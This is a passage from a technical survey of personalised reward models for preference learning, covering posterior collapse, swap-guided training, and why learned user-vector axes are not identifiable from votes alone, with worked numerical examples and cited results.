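A small example shows when the penalty alone can cause collapse. Suppose two equally common types of rater disagree about every pair, and each vote follows the rater's type with probability 0.9. Without a vector, the decoder's best prediction is 0.5, and its loss is 0.693 nats per vote. Now let the vector have one coordinate, with mean 0.9 for one type, −0.9 for the other, and variance 0.19 for both. The sign of a sampled vector gives the right type 98% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.358 nats. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the divergence from the prior is

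$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big),$$

which here is 0.83 nats. If $\beta$ is 1 and training charges the penalty once for each predicted vote, this encoder gains 0.335 nats and pays 0.83, so the objective is higher when every rater gets the prior. The encoder is worth its cost only if $\beta$ is below about 0.4.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used much smaller weights, between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, and still observed collapse. At a weight of 0.000003, a divergence of 0.83 nats in each of the vector's 1,024 coordinates would add a penalty of less than 0.003 nats in total, which is too small to outweigh an improvement in prediction like the one in the example.

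The penalty can still decide the outcome if the decoder doesn't use the vector. Early in training, the encoder's vectors are mostly noise, but the decoder can already make some correct predictions from the answers. If it settles on predicting from the answers alone, changing the vector no longer changes any prediction. The penalty is then the only part of the objective that still depends on the encoder, and it is lowest when the encoder outputs the prior for every rater, however small the penalty's weight. Kim and Kim similarly attribute the collapse to noisy votes, the difficulty of compressing long texts into one vector, and a decoder that can do well enough from the question and answers. In a collapsing run that they plotted, the encoder's means and variances carried some signal at first and then drifted to the prior's values.

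Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, report collapse when votes stay on separate devices and each device holds only a few. They attribute it to the penalty dominating when there are so few votes to predict. For one small language model that already strongly favoured some answers over others, they hid the model's scores from the decoder in half of the training steps, so that the decoder had only the vector to predict from in those steps.

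An encoder should return the prior when a rater's votes reveal nothing about their type. If two types agree on 70% of pairs, the chance of this is 49% for a rater who votes on two random pairs, and still 6% for one who votes on eight. A collapsed encoder returns the prior for every rater, including those whose votes do reveal their type.

### The link to non-identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that collapse and non-identifiability are equivalent under certain conditions. Take a fixed dataset $D$ and a fitted decoder with parameters $\hat\phi$. Then

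$$p(z \mid D; \hat\phi) = p(z) \iff p(D \mid z; \hat\phi) = p(D \mid z'; \hat\phi) \ \text{ for all } z, z'.$$

The cancellation in the toxicity example, which left the prior of 0.7 unchanged, is one half of the proof. For the other half, if the posterior equals the prior, the likelihood must be the same for every vector.

The theorem concerns the exact posterior, which an encoder only approximates. If the exact posterior has collapsed to the prior, no accurate approximation can recover the missing information about the user. But an encoder that can represent only a narrow family of distributions may return the prior even when the exact posterior differs from it.

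The theorem also applies to one dataset and one set of fitted parameters. Wang and colleagues give an example with 5,000 points drawn from two well-separated clusters. In one fit, the model's two components match the two clusters, and the latent variable identifies which cluster a point came from. In another, both components describe the whole dataset, and the latent variable carries no information about the point. Both fits reach the highest possible likelihood, so likelihood gives no reason to prefer the informative one. Collapse can also be partial. In a simpler model, the posterior approached the prior as the team raised the noise in the data, although they computed the posterior by sampling and used no encoder.

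Their definition of non-identifiability requires every value of the latent variable to fit the data equally well, so the identified set must contain every candidate. Partial identification does not produce collapse. Suppose three value sets, A, B and C, are equally probable for the toxicity rater, and nothing is objectionable under C. After the rater marks two crude insults as toxic, the probabilities are 0.497 for A, 0.497 for B and 0.006 for C. The posterior has moved far from the prior, so a developer who checks only for collapse would find nothing wrong, even though the annotations don't help distinguish A from B.

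When a user vector collapses, meaning that the trained decoder ignores it, the votes may still contain information about the user. Another way of training on the same votes may recover it.

### Reversing a rater's votes

Kim and Kim checked for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a rater's votes, then comparing the encoder's outputs for the original and reversed votes. If the two outputs are the same, the encoder isn't using the rater's choices.

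On Pets, they ran this test with two versions of Llama 3. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference between the original and reversed outputs shrank to zero during training. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the means moved apart until the reversed mean was roughly the negative of the original, while the variances stayed about the same. The older method reached 99.7% accuracy with the smaller model and 75.3% with the larger. A shared reward model got 61% with the larger model, so some information about the rater apparently still reached the decoder in those runs.

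Kim and Kim then built the mirror pattern into training. Let $\mu$ and $\ell$ be the encoder's mean and the logarithm of its variance for a rater, and let $\mu_s$ and $\ell_s$ be the same quantities for the reversed votes. Their method, swap-guided preference learning, adds the loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_s)\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_s)\big),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\eta$ is a weight, set to 0.1. The part with the means is 1 if they point in the same direction, one half if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are exactly opposite. The part with the variances is smallest when $\ell$ and $\ell_s$ point in the same direction.

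The method also uses a normalizing flow, a series of reversible transformations, to reshape the encoder's normal distribution into a more complicated one. The flow shifts the vector using only information that changes sign when the votes are reversed, and rescales it using only information that stays the same. The decoder also uses the vector to rescale and shift its representation of each answer, so it can rely on the vector more for some raters than for others. Training took about 2% longer than before on the smaller model.

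### Active units and accuracy

To measure collapse, Kim and Kim counted active units. A coordinate of the vector is active if its mean varies enough from one rater to the next:

$$\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mu_u(D_h)\big) > \delta,$$

where $\mu_u(D_h)$ is the mean of coordinate $u$ for rater $h$ and the threshold $\delta$ is 0.005. They report the share of the 1,024 coordinates that pass. Zero means that the encoder's mean is practically the same for everyone.

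They compared the methods on UltraFeedback-P with three penalty weights, two language models and three random seeds for each combination. The table gives results for the middle weight, 0.000003, at which they considered the older method comparatively stable.

| Rater types and model | Shared model, accuracy | Older method, accuracy | Older method, active units | Swap-guided, accuracy | Swap-guided, active units |
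|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, the older method had no active units in any of the six combinations of weight and model, and its accuracy stayed at about 57%. Swap-guided preference learning reached 61.5% to 62.5%. Since both methods learned from the same votes, the votes contained information about the raters that the older method did not use. Weakening the penalty did not fix this. With two types, the older method also had 0% active units at the smallest of the three weights on both language models, though it had about 90% at the middle weight.

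These accuracies cannot be compared with those of Poddar and colleagues. A shared model scored 62% with two types in this experiment and 50% in theirs, so the votes here cannot all have come from two equally common types who disagree about every pair.

The two-type results also show that user vectors can have many active units and still barely help to predict votes. About 90% of the older method's coordinates were active, and its encoder's output differed from rater to rater, but it beat the shared reward model by only about 0.1 percentage points, less than its own variation between seeds.

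A user vector could record which questions a rater received. Suppose a coordinate has mean 1 for raters whose pairs were mostly about programming and −1 for raters whose pairs were mostly about cooking. With equal numbers of each, the variance of these means is 1, which is 200 times the threshold, so the coordinate counts as active. But if the questions were assigned at random, it carries no information about what the raters value. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) accordingly treats active units as an estimate of an upper bound on identifiability. The estimate is an upper bound because inactive coordinates are nearly useless for telling raters apart and active ones may not be useful either.

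Other experiments by Kim and Kim support this reading. On the smaller model with four types, adding the mirror loss alone to the older method raised the share of active units from 0% to 46%, but accuracy rose only from 57.0% to 57.6%. When they flipped a quarter of the votes and removed the adaptive part of the decoder, 80% of units remained active, but accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 61.4% for the full method on the same votes. When raters supplied only two to four votes each, 31% of the older method's units were active, and it did no better than a shared model.

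The mirror loss also does not account for the improvement by itself. On the larger model, using it with the adaptive decoder but without the flow produced 0% active units, possibly because the cosine depends only on direction. Means of 0.01 and −0.01 therefore satisfy the loss as well as means of 1 and −1, although they are almost indistinguishable from the prior's mean of 0. Removing only the mirror loss gave 62.1% on the larger model, compared with 62.2% for the full method, and lowered the result by three points on the smaller model.

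The decoder's predictions are a better test of whether it uses the vector. Kim and Kim compared the probability it gave to actual votes when it received the rater's own vector with the probability it gave when it received a random draw from the prior. The difference was negligible for the older method and persisted for theirs. Using another rater's vector instead of a random draw would be a stricter comparison, because a random draw may be unlike any vector in the decoder's training, and that alone could make its predictions worse.

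### What the differences between vectors mean

The votes in UltraFeedback-P are simulated from GPT-4's scores of the answers. An "honesty" rater, for example, is a rule that picks the answer with the higher honesty score. Kim and Kim coloured a map of the learned vectors by rater type, and the colours formed clearer clusters under their method than under the older one. They did not give the encoder the types, so the clusters are evidence that the vectors separate raters who vote by different rules. A developer with real votes would still have clusters but would not know the raters' types, and would have to work out whether a cluster reflects honesty, caution or a taste for long answers.

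The mirror loss doesn't help with that. It requires opposite votes to give opposite means, a geometric constraint that can be met equally well whatever the votes are about. The reversed rater also may not resemble anyone. Reversing a vote for dogs over cats gives a vote that the other Pets type would cast, but reversing an honesty rater's votes gives a rater who always prefers the less honest answer, and none of the four types does that.

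Clusters are even weaker evidence when training imposes them. Koo and colleagues repeatedly sort the devices into a fixed number of groups of similar size, then pull each device's vector towards a reference point for its group. This procedure would create separate groups even if everyone had the same preferences.

No such remedy can separate raters whose votes are identical, as the toxicity example shows. Suppose two raters, one with value set A and the other with B, cast the same votes on the same pairs of chatbot answers, where each pair contains a crude insult and a polite, harmless reply. The encoder must give them the same distribution over vectors because it receives only the votes and answers. Reversing their votes gives a hypothetical rater who prefers insults, and the encoder can place that rater exactly opposite them. The mirror loss is then zero and the coordinates can all be active,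 but the two real raters still share one description. Even when two raters' vectors differ, the direction that separates them is unlabelled, and the orientation of the axes is arbitrary.

Asking for more informative votes can separate raters like these. Poddar and colleagues used the encoder to choose the set of pairs whose votes would reveal most about a new rater's vector. In simulated control tasks, this worked as well as choosing pairs at random, with half as many questions. The technique depends on a working encoder, since after a full collapse no vote changes the distribution and every pair looks equally uninformative. It can also choose only from the available pairs, so if none of them sets a polite, demeaning answer against a crude but harmless one, the votes will not separate A and B.

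## User vectors whose axes have no fixed meaning

The individual numbers in a user vector may have no fixed meaning, even when the model makes full use of the vector. For example, votes alone can't justify reading the first number as how much a rater cares about helpfulness and the second as how much they care about honesty. Low-rank reward models illustrate why, because they are simple enough that we can work out which changes to the vectors leave every vote the same.

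A low-rank reward model scores answers with a few functions that all raters share, and each rater's vector sets the weights. As in variational preference learning, a pretrained language model turns question $x$ and answer $y$ into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$, often thousands long. A shared matrix $W$ turns this list into a few scores, for example eight, and the rater's vector $u$ combines them:

$$r_u(x,y) = u^\top W\, e(x,y).$$

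The Bradley-Terry model then converts differences in $r_u$ into vote probabilities. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights, so one rater can reward a quality that another penalises. It also computes the shared scores with a neural network instead of a single matrix.

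### Training and results

Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a table that has a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. A singular value decomposition approximates the table as the product of a matrix of rater vectors and a matrix of pair scores. Training starts from these two matrices and adjusts both to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared length of the rater vectors. For a new rater, the shared functions stay fixed and the system fits only the rater's vector $u$, by ordinary logistic regression. For each question, the system picks the pair of answers whose predicted score difference is most uncertain. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

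The team tested the system on 28 volunteers, using shared functions learned from votes simulated by language models. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers to set their vector and another 15 for evaluation. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

The published accuracy of LoRe is less reliable. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% on Prism, against 62.5% for a shared reward model. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRe's released code formatted each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, and each chosen answer as plain text, so a model could identify the rejected answer from its punctuation. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly what the pretrained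 reward model achieved without personalisation. The paper also reports that Bose and colleagues, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy to this error.

Eldagla and colleagues also built their own version, in which each rater's vector is the sum of a shared part and a personal part. On 200 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset of votes from five countries, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The method could find personal preferences that the team planted in Prism, where accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. The Community Alignment result still doesn't show that the raters agreed with one another, because real preferences may be weaker than the planted ones or take a form that the model can't represent.

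### Two descriptions of the same votes

Take any invertible matrix $A$. Replace $W$ by $AW$ and every rater's vector $u$ by $A^{-\top}u$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$'s transpose. Each score is then

$$(A^{-\top}u)^\top (AW)\,e = u^\top A^{-1} A W e = u^\top W e,$$

exactly as before. In an example with two shared scores, helpfulness and honesty, one rater cares only about helpfulness and has the vector (1, 0), and another cares only about honesty and has the vector (0, 1). Answer P scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and answer Q scores 1 and 2. Let $A$ be a rotation by 45 degrees:

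$$A = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a rotation, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, so the raters and the answers rotate together.

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rater | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Honesty rater | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Answer P | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Answer Q | (1, 2) | (−0.71, 2.12) |

On either set of axes, the helpfulness rater scores P at 3 and Q at 1, so they choose P 88% of the time. The honesty rater scores P at 1 and Q at 2, so they choose P 27% of the time.

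The rotated axes are just as easy to name. The first is proportional to helpfulness minus honesty, which a developer might call "pleasing at the expense of truth". The second is proportional to helpfulness plus honesty, perhaps "overall quality". The helpfulness rater now appears to value quality and pleasing answers equally, while the honesty rater appears to value quality and dislike pleasing answers. Collecting more votes will not help the developer choose between this description and the original one.

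### What changes and what doesn't

Changing the axes does not affect anything that depends only on scores, including the predicted votes and the best answer for each rater. It also does not affect $W^\top u$, which lists the rater's weight on each number in $e(x,y)$. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report $W^\top u$ and avoid interpreting single rows of $W$. They point out that a suitable $A$ can make such a row arbitrarily similar or dissimilar to a concept such as "confidence" without changing any prediction.

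A rotation preserves the distances between raters' vectors, but a general $A$ can change them. For example, a third rater with the vector (1, 0.8) is 0.8 away from the helpfulness rater and 1.02 away from the honesty rater. If we multiply every helpfulness score by 10 and divide every rater's helpfulness weight by 10, all votes stay the same, but the third rater's vector becomes (0.1, 0.8), which is still 0.8 away from the helpfulness rater and only 0.22 away from the honesty rater. A developer who groups raters by distance would now put the third rater in a different group. Comparing the scores that raters give to the same set of answers avoids this problem.

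A model may not need axes with a fixed meaning to choose good answers. Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Latent Bandits*, study the choice of treatments for patients whose hidden state can be learned only up to an invertible linear map and a shift. They prove that this is enough to identify each treatment's expected benefit if the benefit is linear in the state. Their method needs patients who differ in enough ways. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves a similar requirement for personalised reward models: raters' vectors must span the directions of reward that can change the best answer. If every rater cared only about helpfulness, their votes would contain no information about how answers score on honesty, and the model would choose answers badly for a later rater who cared about honesty.

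Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each axis and asked for a label. The labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to some of the traits they had used to simulate the raters. These axes were principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the data. Using principal components fixes one rotation of the axes, but a different mix of raters could produce another, so names for the axes need further support.

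The labels can also depend on which language model writes the texts used to define them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and computed the direction from one text to the other in each pair. For "repetition", the two models' directions had a cosine of −0.25, so they were partly opposed. When the team split each model's texts in half, the two halves gave consistent directions.

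### Priors and constraints that leave the axes free

Variational preference learning puts a standard normal prior on rater vectors, so the density of a vector is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert u\rVert^2/2)$ and depends only on its length. This prior rules out the tenfold rescaling above, since the helpfulness weights would no longer have variance 1. It doesn't rule out any rotation, because rotations preserve length and the decoder can undo them in its first layer. Shenfeld and colleagues put a penalty on squared length, which rotations also leave unchanged. They note the ambiguity, and added the penalty to keep the numbers from growing too large.

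LoRe's constraint that weights be non-negative and sum to 1 rules out most rotations, because rotated weights would usually violate it. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the loss of identifiability to dropping this constraint, but the constraint doesn't fix the axes either. For example, two shared functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ can be replaced by $1.5R_1 - 0.5R_2$ and $1.5R_2 - 0.5R_1$. A rater who cares only about $R_1$, with weights (1, 0), gets the same scores from the new functions with weights (0.75, 0.25), because $0.75 \times 1.5 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 1$ and the $R_2$ terms cancel. The same rater can therefore appear to have a three-to-one mixture of values. Every other permitted pair of weights also has a permitted replacement.

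### Factor indeterminacy and the impossibility theorem

Psychologists met this ambiguity in factor analysis long before reward models existed. Factor analysis explains a person's test scores $t$ by a few latent factors $\xi$, such as general intelligence, through $t = \Lambda\xi + \epsilon$. The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the weight of each factor in each test, and $\epsilon$ is the part specific to each test. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\Lambda$ by $\Lambda A^{-1}$ and $\xi$ by $A\xi$ leaves $t$ unchanged. According to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026), once the scales of $m$ factors are fixed, fixing their axes takes at least $m^2 - m$ more restrictions, which is 56 for eight factors.

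Even after the axes are fixed, a finite set of tests doesn't determine where a person stands on a factor. This problem is called "factor indeterminacy". Suppose four tests each have a correlation of 0.71 with one factor, and their specific parts are independent. The best estimate from the tests then accounts for 80% of the factor's variance. The remaining 20% is uncorrelated with the tests, so reversing the sign of that part gives another variable that fits the model equally well. The two versions of the factor have a correlation of only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they can rank people differently.

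Statisticians have disagreed about whether this is more than ordinary uncertainty about a person's score. Peeters argues that only increasing the number of tests removes the problem, and that describing the uncertainty does not. For raters, the equivalent of more tests is more votes from each person.

Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled when each coordinate corresponds to one underlying factor. If there are at least two true factors and they are independent, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every coordinate without changing the factors' joint distribution. For normal factors, a rotation can do this. Factors with other continuous distributions can be converted to normal variables, rotated, and converted back. A decoder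 that can be any function can undo the mixing, so the observations also stay the same.

The theorem therefore rules out learning disentangled factors from the data alone unless the model is restricted. Low-rank reward models are restricted, since their scores are linear in $u$. Suppose raters reward or penalise helpfulness with equal probability, and independently do the same for honesty. Their vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A 45-degree rotation turns these into (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Each rater now has zero on exactly one axis, so the coordinates are no longer independent. Requiring independence would therefore rule out this rotation, provided that each rater casts enough votes to reveal the pattern. This approach, called independent component analysis, works because the weights here are not normally distributed. It assumes that knowing how much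 someone cares about helpfulness doesn't help predict how much they care about honesty, which is doubtful for many pairs of values.

### Using information about raters to fix the axes

Khemakhem and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, showed how auxiliary information can fix the axes even when the decoder is nonlinear. For raters, the auxiliary variable $a$ could be a country, a questionnaire answer or the reasons they give for their votes. Their identifiable autoencoder gives the latent vector $z$ a prior that depends on $a$, with independent coordinates for each value of $a$:

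$$p(z \mid a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(z_i \mid a).$$

The distributions must also vary enough with $a$. If each of the $n$ coordinates has a distribution with $k$ parameters, the variability condition requires $nk + 1$ values of $a$. Subtracting the parameter vector for one of these values from the parameter vectors for the others must give $nk$ linearly independent vectors. Two normal coordinates whose means and variances can both change therefore require at least five groups of raters.

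The mechanism is easier to see in a linear model, which needs fewer groups. Suppose that raters' weights on helpfulness and honesty are independent within each country, with variances of 4 and 1 in one country and 1 and 4 in another. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 in the first country and −0.6 in the second, so the rotated model violates the prior in both. Only reordering, rescaling or changing the sign of the axes keeps the coordinates uncorrelated in both countries.

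If the second country's variances were 8 and 2, the information would not help. Rescaling the coordinates to have equal variance in the first country would also give them equal variance in the second, and any rotation would then leave them uncorrelated in both. Groups that differ only in their average weights don't fix the axes either when weights are normally distributed. The patients in the study by Balcıoğlu and colleagues differ in this way, which is why the team could recover their states only up to a linear map and a shift.

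The theorem assumes that, within each country, people's values are independent and that the country affects votes only through those values. If raters in one country read a slang word as an insult and raters in the other don't, the difference may appear in the model as a difference in values. The theorem also assumes that observations are a continuous function of $z$ plus noise, so it doesn't automatically cover binary votes. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* that even an identifiable autoencoder can have coordinates that carry almost no information.

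### Anchor items, sparsity and discrete values

Developers can also fix axes with anchor items, which are pairs of answers known to differ in only one respect. If one pair differs only in helpfulness and another only in honesty, and the developer fixes the scores of both pairs, the only $A$ that leaves those scores unchanged is the identity. The method assumes that every rater sees the pairs as the developer does. A rater who finds the "more helpful" answer patronising would be voting on something other than helpfulness.

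Anchors can resolve other ambiguities too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats an answer's appeal as varying around an average, and shows that votes determine neither the average nor the amount of variation. The probabilities that the appeal exceeds each of two known thresholds are enough to determine both.

Sparsity is the assumption that each rater cares about only a few of the values. A developer can apply it by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. The helpfulness rater's sum is 1 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones, so the penalty is lower on the original axes. But suppose the raters' true vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), meaning that both care about helpfulness but they disagree about honesty. Each vector has a sum of 2 on the original axes and 1.41 on the rotated ones. A developer minimising the penalty would then select the rotated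 axes and describe each rater as caring about a single value.

If values are discrete, so that a rater either holds a value or doesn't, most rotations are impossible. In the example with four kinds of rater, each weight is one of two numbers before the rotation and one of three after it. Lee and Gu (2025) prove in *Deep Discrete Encoders* that binary latent variables are identifiable, except for their order, if each has at least three "pure children", which are observed variables that depend on that latent variable alone. For raters, this would mean at least three items per value on which votes depend only on that value. The developer doesn't need to know beforehand which items these are, but must know how many values there are. The result also requires a rule about signs, so that holding a value can't be confused with lacking it. A yes-or-no variable would be the wrong model for people who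 care about honesty to different degrees.

### Comparing fits from several seeds

A practical way to look for free axes is to fit the model several times to the same votes, each time from a different random seed. If the fits predict held-out votes equally well, the developer can compare the vectors that they give to the same raters. The comparison should allow progressively larger changes of axes:

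1. Match each axis in one fit to one axis in the other, allowing changes of order, sign and scale. The mean correlation coefficient is the average strength of correlation between matched axes.
2. Find the rotation that brings the two sets of vectors closest together.
3. Predict one set of vectors from the other by linear regression, and compute $R^2$, the share of variance that the regression explains.

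With two independent weights of equal variance, a fit rotated by 45 degrees has a mean correlation of 0.71 with the original and an $R^2$ of 1. When $R^2$ is perfect but the matched axes correlate poorly, the fits contain the same information about raters on different axes. If a rotation alone aligns the fits perfectly, they also agree on the distances between raters. The developer should estimate the rotation or regression on some raters and test it on others, because a flexible map can fit noise.

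These scores can mislead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial representations with known true factors. The paper didn't compare seeds, but the scores are calculated the same way for that use. The mean correlation approached 1 when the true factors were highly correlated, even though every coordinate mixed several factors. Suppose one fit has two axes, one mixing helpfulness and honesty three to two and the other two to three. If raters' weights on helpfulness and honesty are independent, the mean correlation with the pure axes is 0.83. If those weights have a correlation of 0.9, the mean rises to 0.98, and the developer could mistake mixed axes for matching ones.

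A high mean correlation can also arise by chance. Joshi and colleagues found a mean of 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many coordinates as samples. They consider the score unreliable once the number of coordinates reaches about a tenth of the number of samples. By that standard, a model with eight coordinates needs more than 80 raters, and the 1,024-coordinate vectors that Kim and Kim used would need more than 10,000. Running the comparison on random vectors of the same size shows how high the score gets by chance. The mean correlation can also be high when information is missing. It stayed at 1 when a representation kept only one of ten independent factors, because it is calculated only from the matched pairs. $R^2$ fell in that test and stayed low for noise, but by design it can't distinguish pure axes from linear mixtures.

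Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the votes fix the axes, either. Shenfeld and colleagues start every run from the same decomposition of the vote table, which makes training more stable. It may also lead every run to the same rotation, even if other rotations fit the votes equally well. A more direct test is to rotate a fitted model's vectors and shared functions together and recompute the training objective, including any penalties. If the objective doesn't change, it doesn't fix the axes, even when the seeds agree.

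Comparing the list $W^\top u$ across seeds avoids the problem that the axes have no fixed meaning, but the lists may agree because of what all raters share. In the experiments of Eldagla and colleagues, the shared part of the list was almost identical across ten seeds, with a cosine of 0.9999. Each rater's own list was close to the shared one, so it would also look stable, even though it contained no reproducible information about that rater. Subtracting the average rater's list before comparing would reveal this.

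## Responses in which the candidate values go together

Votes can fit more than one explanation when the answers that raters compare lack variety. If the longer of two answers in a dataset is always the more helpful one, the votes can't show whether raters prefer helpfulness or length. Votes between a short, helpful answer and a longer, less helpful one would settle the question, because the two explanations predict different choices. New answers can't show which axes of a low-rank reward model are right, because rotating the axes changes no predictions.

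### Helpfulness and length in one example

Suppose a developer measures each answer's helpfulness $h$ and length $l$ on the same scale, and models a rater's score as

$$r = w_1 h + w_2 l.$$

If $h = l$ for every answer in the dataset, the score is $(w_1 + w_2)h$, so the votes identify the sum of the weights but not how it divides between helpfulness and length. The table compares three choices of weights that sum to 1, using two pairs of answers. In the pair from the dataset, one answer has $h = l = 2$ and the other has $h = l = 1$. The new pair consists of a short, helpful answer ($h = 3$, $l = 1$) and a long, unhelpful one ($h = 1$, $l = 3$).

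| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Higher-scoring answer wins, pair from the dataset | Short, helpful answer wins, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 88% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 12% |

Even the sign of the length weight is unknown, because a rater with weights (2, −1) dislikes length but would also choose the longer answer in the dataset 73% of the time.

A penalty on the squared weights makes the fitted model give helpfulness and length a weight of 0.5 each, but this result depends on the units. If the developer measures length in units half as large, every answer's length becomes twice its helpfulness, and the same votes and penalty give helpfulness a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 0.4. In the original units, that length weight is 0.8.

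Real features are rarely so perfectly matched. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, calculate how often two correlated features favour different answers. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, this happens in a share

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of pairs, which is 50% for $\rho = 0$, 30% for $\rho = 0.6$ and 14% for $\rho = 0.9$. On all the other pairs, one answer is better on both features and has the higher score under any positive weights. The weights are then identifiable in principle, but the developer needs many more votes to estimate them.

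### What a causal reading of votes requires

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference learning as a problem of causal inference. They define $L(x; y, y')$ as the vote that a person would cast if shown question $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$, with 1 meaning a vote for $y$. Developers want to know its average over everyone, but the dataset contains only the votes of people who actually saw that pair. Under three assumptions the two averages are equal:

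$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'].$$

Consistency requires each recorded vote to be the vote that the person would cast on the question and answers in the dataset. It fails if, for example, a website cuts off long answers, because the raters then judge different texts.

Unconfoundedness requires that what people see be independent of how they would vote. It can fail when raters write their own questions. For example, medical experts may ask about specialised topics and also prefer technical answers.

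Positivity, also called overlap, requires every combination of question and answers to have some chance of appearing. No dataset can come close to covering all possible texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace this requirement with two assumptions about text features. The first, latent sufficiency, is that a set of features captures everything in the question and answers that affects the scores. If raters care about accuracy but the model leaves it out, the estimated effect of length may include the effect of accuracy whenever accurate answers tend to be longer.

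The other replacement, latent positivity, requires every combination of those features to occur. Complete answers are usually long, so a dataset may contain hardly any that are both complete and concise. The features of the question matter too, because if work-related questions almost always get formal answers, the votes can't show how raters would react to an informal answer to such a question.

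These assumptions are sufficient for identification but not necessary. In the example with helpfulness and length, the developer needs only some pairs in which the difference in $h$ does not equal the difference in $l$, because the linear formula then gives the score of every other combination. But the formula may be wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story, so a single weight on length would be wrong for both.

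The researchers tested the effect of correlation using UltraFeedback's scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. A simulated rater gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. They trained reward models on the text and votes, without the feature scores. They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs where the two features favoured different answers.

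| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs barely fell, so the problem would have been hard to notice on an ordinary test set. Correlation accounts for only part of the 9.8-point gap in the last row, since the gap was already 4.8 points without it. Conflicting pairs may be harder because the two differences partly cancel, leaving the answers with similar scores. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would meet in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, because none of their training sets had perfect correlation.

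### When users' aims influence their questions

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts, who choose the detailed answer 80% of the time, and half are laypeople, who choose it 30% of the time. If experts ask only technical questions and laypeople only everyday ones, the detailed answer wins 80% of votes on technical questions and 30% on everyday ones. A developer might conclude that technical questions call for detail, and then give detailed answers to laypeople who ask technical questions. If the developer instead assigned questions to users at random, the detailed answer would win 55% of votes on both kinds, so the developer could tell that the difference came from the users.

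Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In its helpfulness part, raters asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. In its harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the less harmful one. An extended version adds synthetic votes on the other criterion, so it also includes requests for assistance judged on harmlessness and provocations judged on helpfulness. The researchers varied the share of training pairs in which the type of prompt matched the criterion used to judge the answers, from 50% (no link between them) to 100% (the original design).

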